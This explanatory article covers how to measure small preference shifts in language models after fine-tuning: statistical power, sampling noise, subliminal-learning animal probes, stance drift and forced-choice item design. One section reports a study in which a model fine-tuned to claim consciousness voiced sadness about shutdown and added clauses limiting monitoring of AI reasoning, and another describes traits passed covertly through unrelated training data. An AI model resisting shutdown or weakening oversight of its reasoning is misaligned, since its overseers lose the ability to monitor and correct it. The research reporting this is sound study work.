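# Measuring small shifts in a language model's preferences after fine-tuning

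## What a preference shift is and why small ones are hard to see

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions or do a single job well, but it can also unintentionally change other behaviour, including the model's preferences. A preference is a stable tendency to choose one kind of option over another, such as proofreading over poetry when a user offers both. A preference shift is the change in such a tendency from before fine-tuning to after.

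Big shifts are easy to find, and simple averages can be enough to show them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-3B, a small open model, on two public datasets and asked each resulting model fifty questions about immigration, with five answers per question. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

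Suppose a model chooses between pairs of tasks, and fine-tuning raises the utility of proofreading tasks (a number for how strongly the model tends to choose them) by 0.2 logits. If the model used to pick proofreading half the time, it now picks it 55% of the time. A quick probe, which is a set of preference questions scored by simple percentages, will usually miss this five-point change if it collects only about a hundred answers before fine-tuning and a hundred after.

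A shift of five percentage points can still matter. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose wants to know what else changed, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, give a practical reason to check preferences too, which is that a model might steer conversations towards the tasks it favours or work less hard on the others. Researchers tracing a dataset's effects have to measure small shifts even when the total shift is large. In the WildChat run, the neutral stance came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps, so finding which examples were responsible means comparing copies of the model saved close together in training, which differ only slightly. Small shifts also matter across successive versions of a product. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that an update can alter a model's basic response patterns to identical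 prompts, so that evidence about one version is out of date once the next is released. Five releases that each added 0.2 logits would move an even choice to 73%, although each shift would look small on its own.

### How a model produces a choice

The pieces of text that a model predicts are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Usually the software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If a prompt asks for "A" or "B" and nothing else, the whole choice comes down to two scores, z(A) and z(B), and the probability of answering A is

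p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(A) − z(B)) / T)).

T is the temperature, a setting that the user can change. A low temperature enlarges the differences between the scores, and a high one shrinks them. At temperature 0, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score.

Engineers call the raw scores logits. Statisticians use the same word for the logarithm of the odds of an event, which is what we mean by a shift of 0.2 logits. At temperature 1, the difference between two raw scores, z(A) − z(B), is exactly the log-odds of choosing A. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) builds on this relationship to show that the rule a model uses to pick a token has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise.

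Part of the difficulty follows from the formula. A shift of 0.2 logits moves a 50% choice to 55%, an 80% choice to 83%, and a 95% choice to only 96%, so it is hard to see on questions where the model already leans heavily to one side. At temperature 0, the shift flips the choice on pairs where proofreading had trailed by less than 0.2 logits and changes nothing on the rest.

Sampling is the obvious reason the same question gets different answers. With an open model, a researcher can read the first token's probabilities directly instead of sampling repeated answers, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) did for twenty models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*.

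Some variation remains even so. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, which in turn affects rounding. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in which one model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The effect persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes it as large enough to invalidate benchmark comparisons that ignore it.

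This computing noise shows mainly in close choices, which are also where a real shift shows best. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts fifty times each on four models and tracked the token probabilities. The raw scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, because softmax is nearly flat at both ends. About 1% of the probabilities varied by as much as five points, the size of the invented shift. The noise is at least random, so most of it should average out over many questions.

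The wording of a question can also change a model's answers. Lin describes a test by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier work had found in GPT models. Repeating the question does not remove this effect, because every repetition uses the same labels.

### Preference as a tendency to choose

None of this requires a view about whether a model feels anything. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, expressly to set aside questions of consciousness and pleasure. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, similarly defines a trait as a systematic pattern in the responses, whatever causes it.

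The word "stable" in the definition matters more. When Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, the order in which a model ranked its options was fairly stable, but the strength of its preference was not. Moving an option to another place in the menu could change that strength, as could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. A shift of 0.2 logits changes the strength of a preference but leaves most rankings as they were, so it falls in the less stable part of the behaviour.

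Some picks also don't reflect any real tendency. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and the models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced choice removes those answers, so the model must pick one of the options offered. *Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests that a model with no preference may then follow a fixed habit, such as always answering "A".

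It also matters whether the model only answers a question about what it would prefer or picks a task and then has to do it. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the second kind of choice, with a prompt borrowed from Wang and colleagues that shows two tasks and tells the model to write A or B on the first line and then complete the chosen task. Economists distinguish stated from revealed preferences, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) brought the terms to language models by comparing the principles that models endorse with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios were still hypothetical, since nothing followed from the answer. The objection seems right. A detailed trolley scenario is a better question than an abstract one, but the model still only has to answer it, and models' stated choices can differ from the ones they act on, as people's do.

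### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the percentages do move after fine-tuning. At least three different things could have happened.

Some options may have moved relative to others, as in the invented case. This is a preference shift in the plain sense.

Or the model may have become sharper, meaning that it follows its utilities more consistently. Sharpness multiplies every difference between utilities, so increasing it makes all the choices more lopsided without changing the ranking.

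Or the model may switch more often between different rankings of the tasks from one answer to the next.

The table shows the invented case with three rival tasks. In the last column, the model follows two orderings equally often, whereas before it followed only one. Proofreading is 1.5 logits higher than before in one ordering and 1.5 lower in the other.

| Share of choices for proofreading, against | Before | Proofreading raised by 0.2 logits | All differences multiplied by 1.2 | Switching between two orderings |
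|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 73% | 77% | 77% | 65% |
| Summarising | 50% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Poetry | 27% | 31% | 23% | 35% |

A probe that compared proofreading only with translation would give 77% whether the model's preference for proofreading had grown or its existing preferences had merely sharpened. The poetry row distinguishes these two cases. Switching between orderings is harder to detect, because its averages look just like those of a model whose preferences have become less sharp. In the comparison with summarising, switching doesn't change the average at all, even though any single answer now depends heavily on which ordering is in force.

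Changes in sharpness are common and can be very large. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's top answer to a multiple-choice question leads the runner-up. Training a raw model into an assistant multiplied that lead by about two to twenty. The trained models also switched answers less often when a prompt suggested another one, but mostly because their leads were larger; the suggestion shifted their preferences no less. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also finds more concentrated output after instruction tuning in nearly all the models and tasks it covers. A light fine-tuning should change sharpness less than full assistant training does, but even a factor of 1.2 is enough to imitate the invented shift on some pairs.

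A measured shift need not come from the content of the training data. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies models trained on their own answers. The standard recipe cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling and goes over the data twice in each round, and it steadily reduced the model's uncertainty about its answers. Sampling without the cut-off and going over the data once kept that uncertainty level. Two studies could therefore use similar data and find different "shifts" because their training scripts used different settings.

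The evidence for switching is newer. Psychologists have long separated two accounts of why a person's choices vary. Either the preference itself changes from moment to moment and the responses match it, or the preference is fixed and the responses contain errors. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a reply to a 2010 paper by Kalenscher and colleagues, compared these accounts by reanalysing thirty people's choices between lotteries. Changing but orderly preferences fitted six of them best, and a fixed preference with errors fitted eight best. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined a similar question in seven open models, which compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. A mixture of several orderings often predicted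 the choices better than a single ordering with noise. The result could also depend on what a model was comparing. For example, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one ordering on the moral dilemmas and about three on the jokes.

### Error and the size of a study

Every percentage in a preference study is an estimate, and a few terms from statistics and psychological testing describe how far to trust it.

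The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited similar data would give. With 100 independent answers and a true rate near 50%, it is five percentage points. For the difference between two models with 100 answers each, it is about seven, which is larger than the hypothetical shift. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real shift of a given size. For the hypothetical shift, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, it would be roughly one in nine.

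Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Lin distinguishes agreement between repeated sittings of a test, between differently worded versions of it, and between the items within it. Validity is the degree to which a score means what its users take it to mean. One kind of reliability is easy to get with language models, because at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answers at every sitting. But those answers can consistently reflect a fixed habit of choosing "A" rather than a preference.

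### One test-taker or a population

Psychological tests assume that a person is taking them. When a language model answers instead, it is less clear what the respondent is. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) describes two possibilities. The model may be one individual whose answers vary a little, or it may be a population, with each prompt and each random sample producing a different member's answer.

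They tested both the individual view and the population view. Treating each model as an individual, they compared its answers to a fifty-item personality questionnaire with those of about a million people, and found that the models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. The population view required models whose answers varied, but without an assigned persona or a pre-set first answer, the responses differed too little for the intended analysis, even at higher temperatures. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) supports the individual view. Models rated words repeatedly, and on average 16.9% of the variation came from reactions specific to one model and one word, beyond any general tendency of that model to rate high or low. This suggests that models have repeatable individual differences that can be measured, though they account for a modest share of the variation.

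The choice between the two views determines what counts as error. In the invented case, suppose 1,000 answers come from twenty wordings of the prompt, fifty from each. If the question is about this model under only these twenty wordings, the only error comes from sampling, and the standard error is about 1.6 points. Reading the token probabilities directly would remove nearly all of it. But if the twenty wordings stand in for all the ways a user might phrase the request, the differences between wordings also count as error. If the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error rises to 2.7 points, and more sampling from the same twenty wordings cannot bring it below 2.2. One mistake Lin lists is analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they were 1,000 independent participants, which makes the margins of error too narrow.

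Comparing two models on the same wordings cancels out any effect a wording has equally on both. It does not cancel out differences in how far fine-tuning moved the answers from one wording to another. Most people who ask about side effects want an answer that holds for wordings they have not tried, so for them these differences are error, and they need more wordings rather than more draws.

Fine-tuning raises the same issue, because a second training run on the same data with a different random seed produces a slightly different model. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model can consider that model alone, but a claim about the dataset applies to the whole population of possible training runs, of which one model is a sample of one.

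## How quick preference probes work and what they can detect

Researchers usually look for preference shifts by asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and comparing how often it gives each answer. Some ask for its favourite animal, while others ask how it would regard being shut down, what it thinks about immigration, or which of two tasks it would choose. Quick probes like these have revealed some large and surprising effects. The smallest effect they can detect depends on the number of questions, how much the shift varies between questions, and the model used for comparison.

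### Favourite animals

The favourite-animal questions come from research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a model (the teacher) that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and threw out any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The tone of the answers can change too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

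The probe has fifty questions. One asks the model to name its favourite animal in a single word, and another asks which animal "speaks to your soul". Researchers ask the model each question many times, calculate the percentage of answers that contain the target animal's name, and average the fifty percentages.

Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary English instead of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase a thousand plain sentences about topics such as microscopes and software updates. Another model removed unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed any connected with the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. They also fine-tuned a control model in the same way, but on paraphrases from a model that had not been told to love anything. Each model answered every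 question 200 times, so each percentage below is based on 10,000 answers.

| Animal | Control model | Student of animal-loving teacher | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value | Difference (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 | 3.5 | below 0.001 | 0.79 |
| Eagle | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 | 2.9 | below 0.001 | 0.61 |
| Owl | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.131 | 0.27 |
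| Elephant | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| Wolf | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.50 |

The owl gained more points than the elephant, but only the elephant's gain is significant by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero.) To meet that standard, a gain must be at least about twice its standard error. The standard error can be calculated from the published 95% confidence interval, which is 3.92 standard errors wide (1.96 on either side of the estimate). The elephant's interval runs from 1.0 to 4.3 points, so its standard error is 0.84 and its gain is about 3.1 times that. The owl's interval runs from −1.1 to 8.2 points, so its standard error is 2.37 and its gain is only 1.5 times that.

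The owl's standard error is larger because the difference between the two models varied more from question to question for the owl than for the elephant. Gisler and colleagues averaged the differences on the fifty questions and divided their standard deviation by √50 to get the standard error. Their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for the elephant differences and about 17 for the owl differences. Random sampling explains little of the owl's spread. With 200 answers from each model, it would give the owl differences a standard deviation of at most about 3.6 points. The rest must be real variation between questions. Fine-tuning moved the answers to some questions strongly towards the owl, while others barely moved or even moved away from it.

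Asking the same fifty questions more often would hardly have helped, because even unlimited answers would only have cut the owl's standard error from 2.4 points to 2.3. Using more questions would have helped a good deal. If new questions varied as much as the old ones, about 170 questions would be enough to detect a true shift of 3.6 points four times out of five.

The two p-values also do not show that the elephant moved and the owl stayed put. The gap between their shifts is one point, with a standard error of about 2.5 if the two estimates are independent, so the data fit equal shifts perfectly well. In logits the two shifts are almost the same anyway, 0.29 and 0.27. The wolf gained the fewest points of the five but moved by 0.50 logits, because a move from 3.4% to 5.5% is a large change in the odds. Percentages put the last three animals in the order owl, elephant, wolf, and logits reverse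 it. (These logits come from averages over fifty questions, so they are approximate.)

The choice of control model matters as much as the arithmetic. Fine-tuning on the control teacher's paraphrases raised the elephant's rate by 2.8 points over the original model and the eagle's by 5.3. Measured against the original model, the elephant's rate would have risen by 5.4 points, with more than half of that gain unrelated to the teacher's preference for elephants.

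Control models can also differ from one another. Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences hostile to the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and the students of dolphin- and eagle-loving teachers still shifted by 18.1 and 12.8 points. The control model for the hostile eagle sentences named the eagle 13.5% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the neutral-sentence control. Two measurements of the original model were much closer, at 13.6% and 14.0%. The gap between the controls is larger than the owl's entire shift and could come from the sentences or from chance variation in training. The published intervals cover only variation between questions, not between training runs.

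van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, did include them. They repeated the number experiment on three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues had used. They fine-tuned each student five times with different random seeds, asked fifty questions a hundred times each, and based their intervals on the variation between the five runs. They also added actors and politicians to the animals, and chess moves to the numbers.

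The original finding held up, but the size of the effect varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after control training and about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred Trump, a shift of about 8.6 logits. Ministral 8B hardly changed. Chess moves generally carried the preference more weakly than numbers. The effect may also depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small add-on to the network, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests.

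Some Qwen results were the opposite of what was expected. After training on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher, the model named elephants less often than the control did, and the same happened with dogs and tigers. This may be because the model's answers had deteriorated. Van der Weijden and colleagues used another model to sort the animal answers and found that only about half named a single animal as asked, compared with 99% for the control. If none of the other answers contained "elephant", the model would name elephants half as often even if its preference for them over other animals had not changed. A fall from 10% to 5%, for example, is 0.75 logits, and counting names is not enough to distinguish it from a real loss of preference.

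Multiple choice avoids most stray answers, but a model may favour a particular letter regardless of the option it labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) listed five animals with letters and read the probability of each letter directly. The paper also applied this probe to students trained by Cloud's method, and the student whose teacher preferred lions did not show its largest change on the lion. A preference that appears under one format and fades under another could be real but narrow, or it could be an artefact of the first format, and neither probe can determine which.

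### Preferences of a model that claims to be conscious

Questions about animals can track a preference that researchers planted, but *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked for unplanted ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples to say that it was conscious and had feelings, while still calling itself an AI. They then tested it on twenty preferences that the examples never mentioned, including its views on shutdown, persistent memory, and people monitoring its written reasoning. Some tests were single questions, and others were longer conversations in which an automated auditor played a human colleague.

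The model's preferences shifted most strongly on self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which it had not done before. When the simulated colleague invited it to help with a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. But it stayed cooperative and acted on these preferences only when invited to. Chua and colleagues saw no clear change in its views on having a physical body or on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

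Several comparison models help explain the result. A copy trained to say that it was running on a toaster did not differ significantly from the original, so training a model to make odd claims about itself is not enough to produce the shifts. Chua and colleagues also trained a copy to deny consciousness, and another to claim that it was a conscious human, which behaved somewhat differently. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as a conscious AI moved its preferences in mostly the same directions as fine-tuning did, but much further. The fine-tuned model may therefore have been playing a role it had learned before fine-tuning.

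A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a related argument after asking an unmodified GPT-4.1 how good or bad each of the twenty things would be for a "conscious AI". The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the published shifts. This was one answer to one prompt, but if the result holds up, fine-tuning mainly changed the model's description of itself, and most of the twenty shifts followed from its existing opinions about conscious AIs. The shifts would then be closer to a single finding than to twenty separate ones. Chua and colleagues agreed that most of the preferences were in line with expectations, but pointed to differences between models that still need explaining. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers discussed autonomy less than GPT-4.1's did.

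The shifts went in the same directions but were weaker in the open-weight models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) points out that testing Qwen3 at a single size cannot show how the effect depends on scale. Weak effects are also harder to establish statistically. Another commenter read the DeepSeek results as showing roughly no effect on most of the questions about safety research, and objected to 95% intervals calculated from only six observations.

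A 95% confidence interval built from six observations is wide. The correct multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about one standard deviation on either side of the average. With thirty observations, the number the commenter recommended for each model and category, it would extend only 0.37 standard deviations. The commenter also objected that the original model had no error bars, although the automated conversations vary from one run to the next. These problems matter little for a shift as large as GPT-4.1's on shutdown, but they matter for DeepSeek, whose "weaker" effect could be small or absent.

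### Stances on public questions

The fine-tuning experiments on immigration described earlier were part of a larger study. Bhatia and colleagues began with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an existing dataset, removed the purely factual ones, and sorted the rest into eleven topics. They kept fifty questions per topic, 550 in all, and sampled five answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A topic's score is the average of these probabilities over its questions.

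Free-form answers are closer to how people use a model than one-word favourites, but they make the score depend on the judge. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 92% of them. The remaining errors would mostly cancel out when comparing two versions of a model if the error rate were constant, but not if it changed with the model's style, which fine-tuning often alters. For example, Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models trained on WildChat became more neutral because the dataset's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies. A higher neutral score could therefore mean a more balanced opinion or more reluctance to give one.

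After this first fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues applied preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They tried three methods (PPO, DPO and SIMPO) on a popular public dataset and reported "minimal to no value drift". Yet in their table the probability of a supportive stance on climate change rises by 0.27 under SIMPO and 0.20 under PPO. A rise of 0.27 is at least 1.1 logits whatever the starting probability, more than five times the shift in the invented case. It is also too large to be sampling noise. With 250 answers per topic from each model, sampling contributes at most about 0.045 to the standard error of a difference.

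In the section on the first fine-tuning, the 0.15 rise in supportive answers after training on Alpaca counted as evidence that different datasets give models different values. Perhaps the later changes looked minimal beside the 0.38 that WildChat produced. But the study doesn't set a threshold for how large a change must be to count as drift, and the conclusion depends heavily on that choice. The table contains 27 changes, one for each combination of three methods, three topics and three stances. Fifteen of them count as drift at a threshold of 0.10, six at 0.15, and none at 0.30. Any of these thresholds could be reasonable, but a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can reach whichever conclusion looks best.

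The study's broader claim has better support because it rests on much larger differences. When Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs that took clearly opposite sides on an issue, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 while PPO left it unchanged, a contrast that would hold under any plausible threshold.

### Choices between tasks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests preferences in much the same way as in the invented case. It reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview puts them in its section on model welfare, which considers whether the model might have interests that matter morally. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic used pairwise comparisons over 3,600 synthetic tasks. *Clio*, from the same notes, reports that patterns in actual conversations informed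 3,170 of those tasks.

Across all the models, the strongest predictors of a model's preference for a task were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was judged to be. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model whose preferences had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that it tended to choose complex tasks with room for independent exploration.

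Describing a model as "the first model with a significant correlation" can lead readers to the same mistake as with the elephant and the owl, because one model can pass the significance threshold and its predecessor just miss it when the two barely differ. A significant correlation can also be very small. If it is calculated over all 3,600 tasks and treats them as independent, a correlation of just 0.033 would be significant.

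Correlations can also rise because a model's choices have become more consistent, since random noise in the choices weakens every correlation. Suppose the true correlation between preference and difficulty is 0.40 in two models. If noise makes up half the variation in the first model's preference scores and a fifth in the second's, the measured correlations will be about 0.28 and 0.36. The second model would appear to prefer difficult tasks more strongly, although the underlying preference is the same in both. The size of this effect in Anthropic's results depends on how noisy each model's scores were.

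Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also covers task preferences and choices between helpfulness and measures for the model's own welfare. Mythos 5.1 chose the welfare measures less often than most earlier models did. Its ratings of its own situation were mildly positive and highly consistent across automated interviews. But the concern it expressed most often was that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Consistent answers do not rule out that possibility, because they show only that the interviews are reliable.

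Comparing successive Claude models can show that a new model chooses differently, but not which part of its training caused the change, because the models differ in many ways at once. To trace a shift to one part of the training, Anthropic would need a control model trained without that part. Comparing releases is still a sensible way to track how its products change over time.

### Where a quick probe is enough

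Quick probes take little compute. The whole reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues covered about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and random seed in about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards. Generating the data, fine-tuning the student and testing it took less than half an hour per combination on average. At that speed, a researcher can screen dozens of datasets and save more careful methods for the ones that look suspicious. Judging long answers costs more, and Bhatia and colleagues limited themselves to fifty questions per topic because of the cost of GPT-4o.

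Open-ended probes can also find things nobody thought to look for. A question that accepts any animal as an answer will reveal a liking for dragons even if the researcher only had owls in mind. Researchers noticed Qwen's collapse into stray answers because the model was free to give them. The consciousness study tested for side effects in twenty areas outside its training data and found them in most. A test with a fixed list of options would have missed the clauses the model wrote into the monitoring proposal.

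Simple percentages also require very few assumptions. They don't require a model to have one consistent ranking of the options, which is useful because there is evidence that some models switch between several. A percentage is a good measure of whether an answer became more common, but judging which of two preferences moved further requires assumptions about scale, as the wolf and owl example shows.

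Quick probes are enough to detect large effects. A student model that names owls 48 percentage points more often than before, or names Donald Trump in 78% of its answers, has clearly changed, and a better scale would only make the measurement more precise.

The hypothetical shift of 0.2 logits would add 4.6 points to the dolphin's control rate in the paraphrase study, 2.5 to the owl's and 0.7 to the wolf's. Given the standard errors in the table, the probe would have about a 50% chance of detecting this shift for the elephant and at most a 25% chance for each of the other animals. Those chances might be somewhat better in practice, because a smaller shift would probably vary less between questions. Even so, a study that found no shift with this probe could easily have missed one of this size.

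## Writing forced-choice items

Detecting a shift of 0.2 logits takes many comparable answers, which are easier to get with forced choices between two options. Comparing how strongly the model agrees with a statement such as "I enjoy proofreading" before and after fine-tuning is less reliable, because a rating depends heavily on how the model uses the scale, and fine-tuning could change that too.

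### Why agree/disagree ratings mislead

Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say. Researchers call this acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size. Questionnaire writers guard against it by including reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait. Someone who agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" is probably agreeing out of habit.

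Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to separate a model's traits from its response bias, meaning a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. A trait moves the ratings of the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while response bias moves them in the same direction. On a scale with midpoint m, therefore,

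trait = m + ½ (average forward rating − average reverse rating)

bias = ½ (average forward rating + average reverse rating) − m.

Suppose a model gives 4 out of 5 to "I enjoy proofreading" and also 4 to "I find proofreading tedious". Its trait score is 3, which is neutral, and its bias is +1. If fine-tuning raised both ratings to 4.5, a questionnaire with only the first statement would suggest that the model had grown fonder of proofreading, even though its trait score was still 3.

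Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the forward items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits. Among the models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with the forward items also agreed more with the reverse-keyed ones. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

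The study also covered 24 measures of risk-taking, making 29 instruments in all. The more evenly an instrument balanced its forward and reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers looked, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29. Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a good test. On balanced instruments the coefficients fell to around zero or below, because most of the apparent reliability came from models repeating the same bias.

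No standard correction would remove this bias, because its direction differs between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same variation with yes/no questions about logic, where some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Models' biases also don't fully match those of people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine earlier models for five known survey biases, and none matched the human pattern on all five.

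The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between separate models. An original model and its fine-tuned copy may share much of their bias, and most of it would then cancel when the two are compared. But a researcher who uses only forward items cannot check whether this happens.

Forced choice does not solve the problem by itself. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the risk-taking measures, which included choices between lotteries with the options in fixed positions. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that habitually answers "B" will appear to prefer risk.

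### Choosing and pairing the options

Before writing any items, a researcher needs to define the population the options will be drawn from. In the invented case, this could be short writing tasks that a user might give an assistant, in four categories: proofreading, translation, summarising and poetry. Each category should cover the same subjects and lengths. If medicine came up only in the proofreading tasks, a growing preference for medicine would look like a growing preference for proofreading.

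Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, by writing a scenario for each of the 224 combinations of seven themes, four kinds of decision and eight values. Removing options that a model might choose for unrelated reasons also helps. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) dropped two statements about voting from a pool of 100 personality items because voting also depends on political views and eligibility.

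Each pair should contain options from two different categories, and every combination of categories should appear equally often. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) set three further conditions for their value dilemmas: no legal, safety or contractual rule may settle the choice, the chooser must be entitled to make the decision, and the options must be similar in length and framing.

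A small shift is easiest to detect in pairs where the original model picks each option about half the time, and a pilot run on that model can find them. The researcher should choose pairs without looking at the fine-tuned model's answers, then collect new answers from the original model as the baseline. Some pairs will look even in the pilot partly by chance, so if the pilot answers were the baseline, those pairs would seem to shift after fine-tuning even if nothing had changed. A few lopsided pairs are still worth keeping because they help distinguish a shift in preference from a change in sharpness, which is how consistently the model picks the option it prefers.

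### Matching the two options

A model may pick an option because it sounds admirable. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, and it is a particular risk with models trained to be helpful and inoffensive. If fine-tuning strengthens this tendency, the model will pick all such options more often. Pairing options that sound equally admirable should cancel most of this effect.

Okada and colleagues tested the idea on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They generated fifty random personality profiles, turned each into a short description of a persona, and told the models to answer as that person would. For each persona, the models rated the accuracy of sixty statements on a seven-point scale. They also compared the same statements in thirty pairs, using a seven-point scale to indicate which statement was more accurate and by how much. The models completed both versions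 twice for each persona, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give a really good impression.

To match the pairs, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, thirty times each. An optimisation program then selected thirty pairs of statements about different traits, minimising the largest gap in desirability within a pair. The largest gap was 0.18 and the average was 0.03. The program paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00, and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03. To check the models' ratings, the researchers had both models score 100 adjectives that people had already rated for desirability. Each model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the human ones.

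When the models rated single statements, the instruction to make a good impression shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. This count somewhat overstates the improvement, because with fifty personas and a correction for multiple tests, a shift had to be around half a standard deviation or more to count as significant. The shifts did shrink markedly in every model, but some models still showed a noticeable one.

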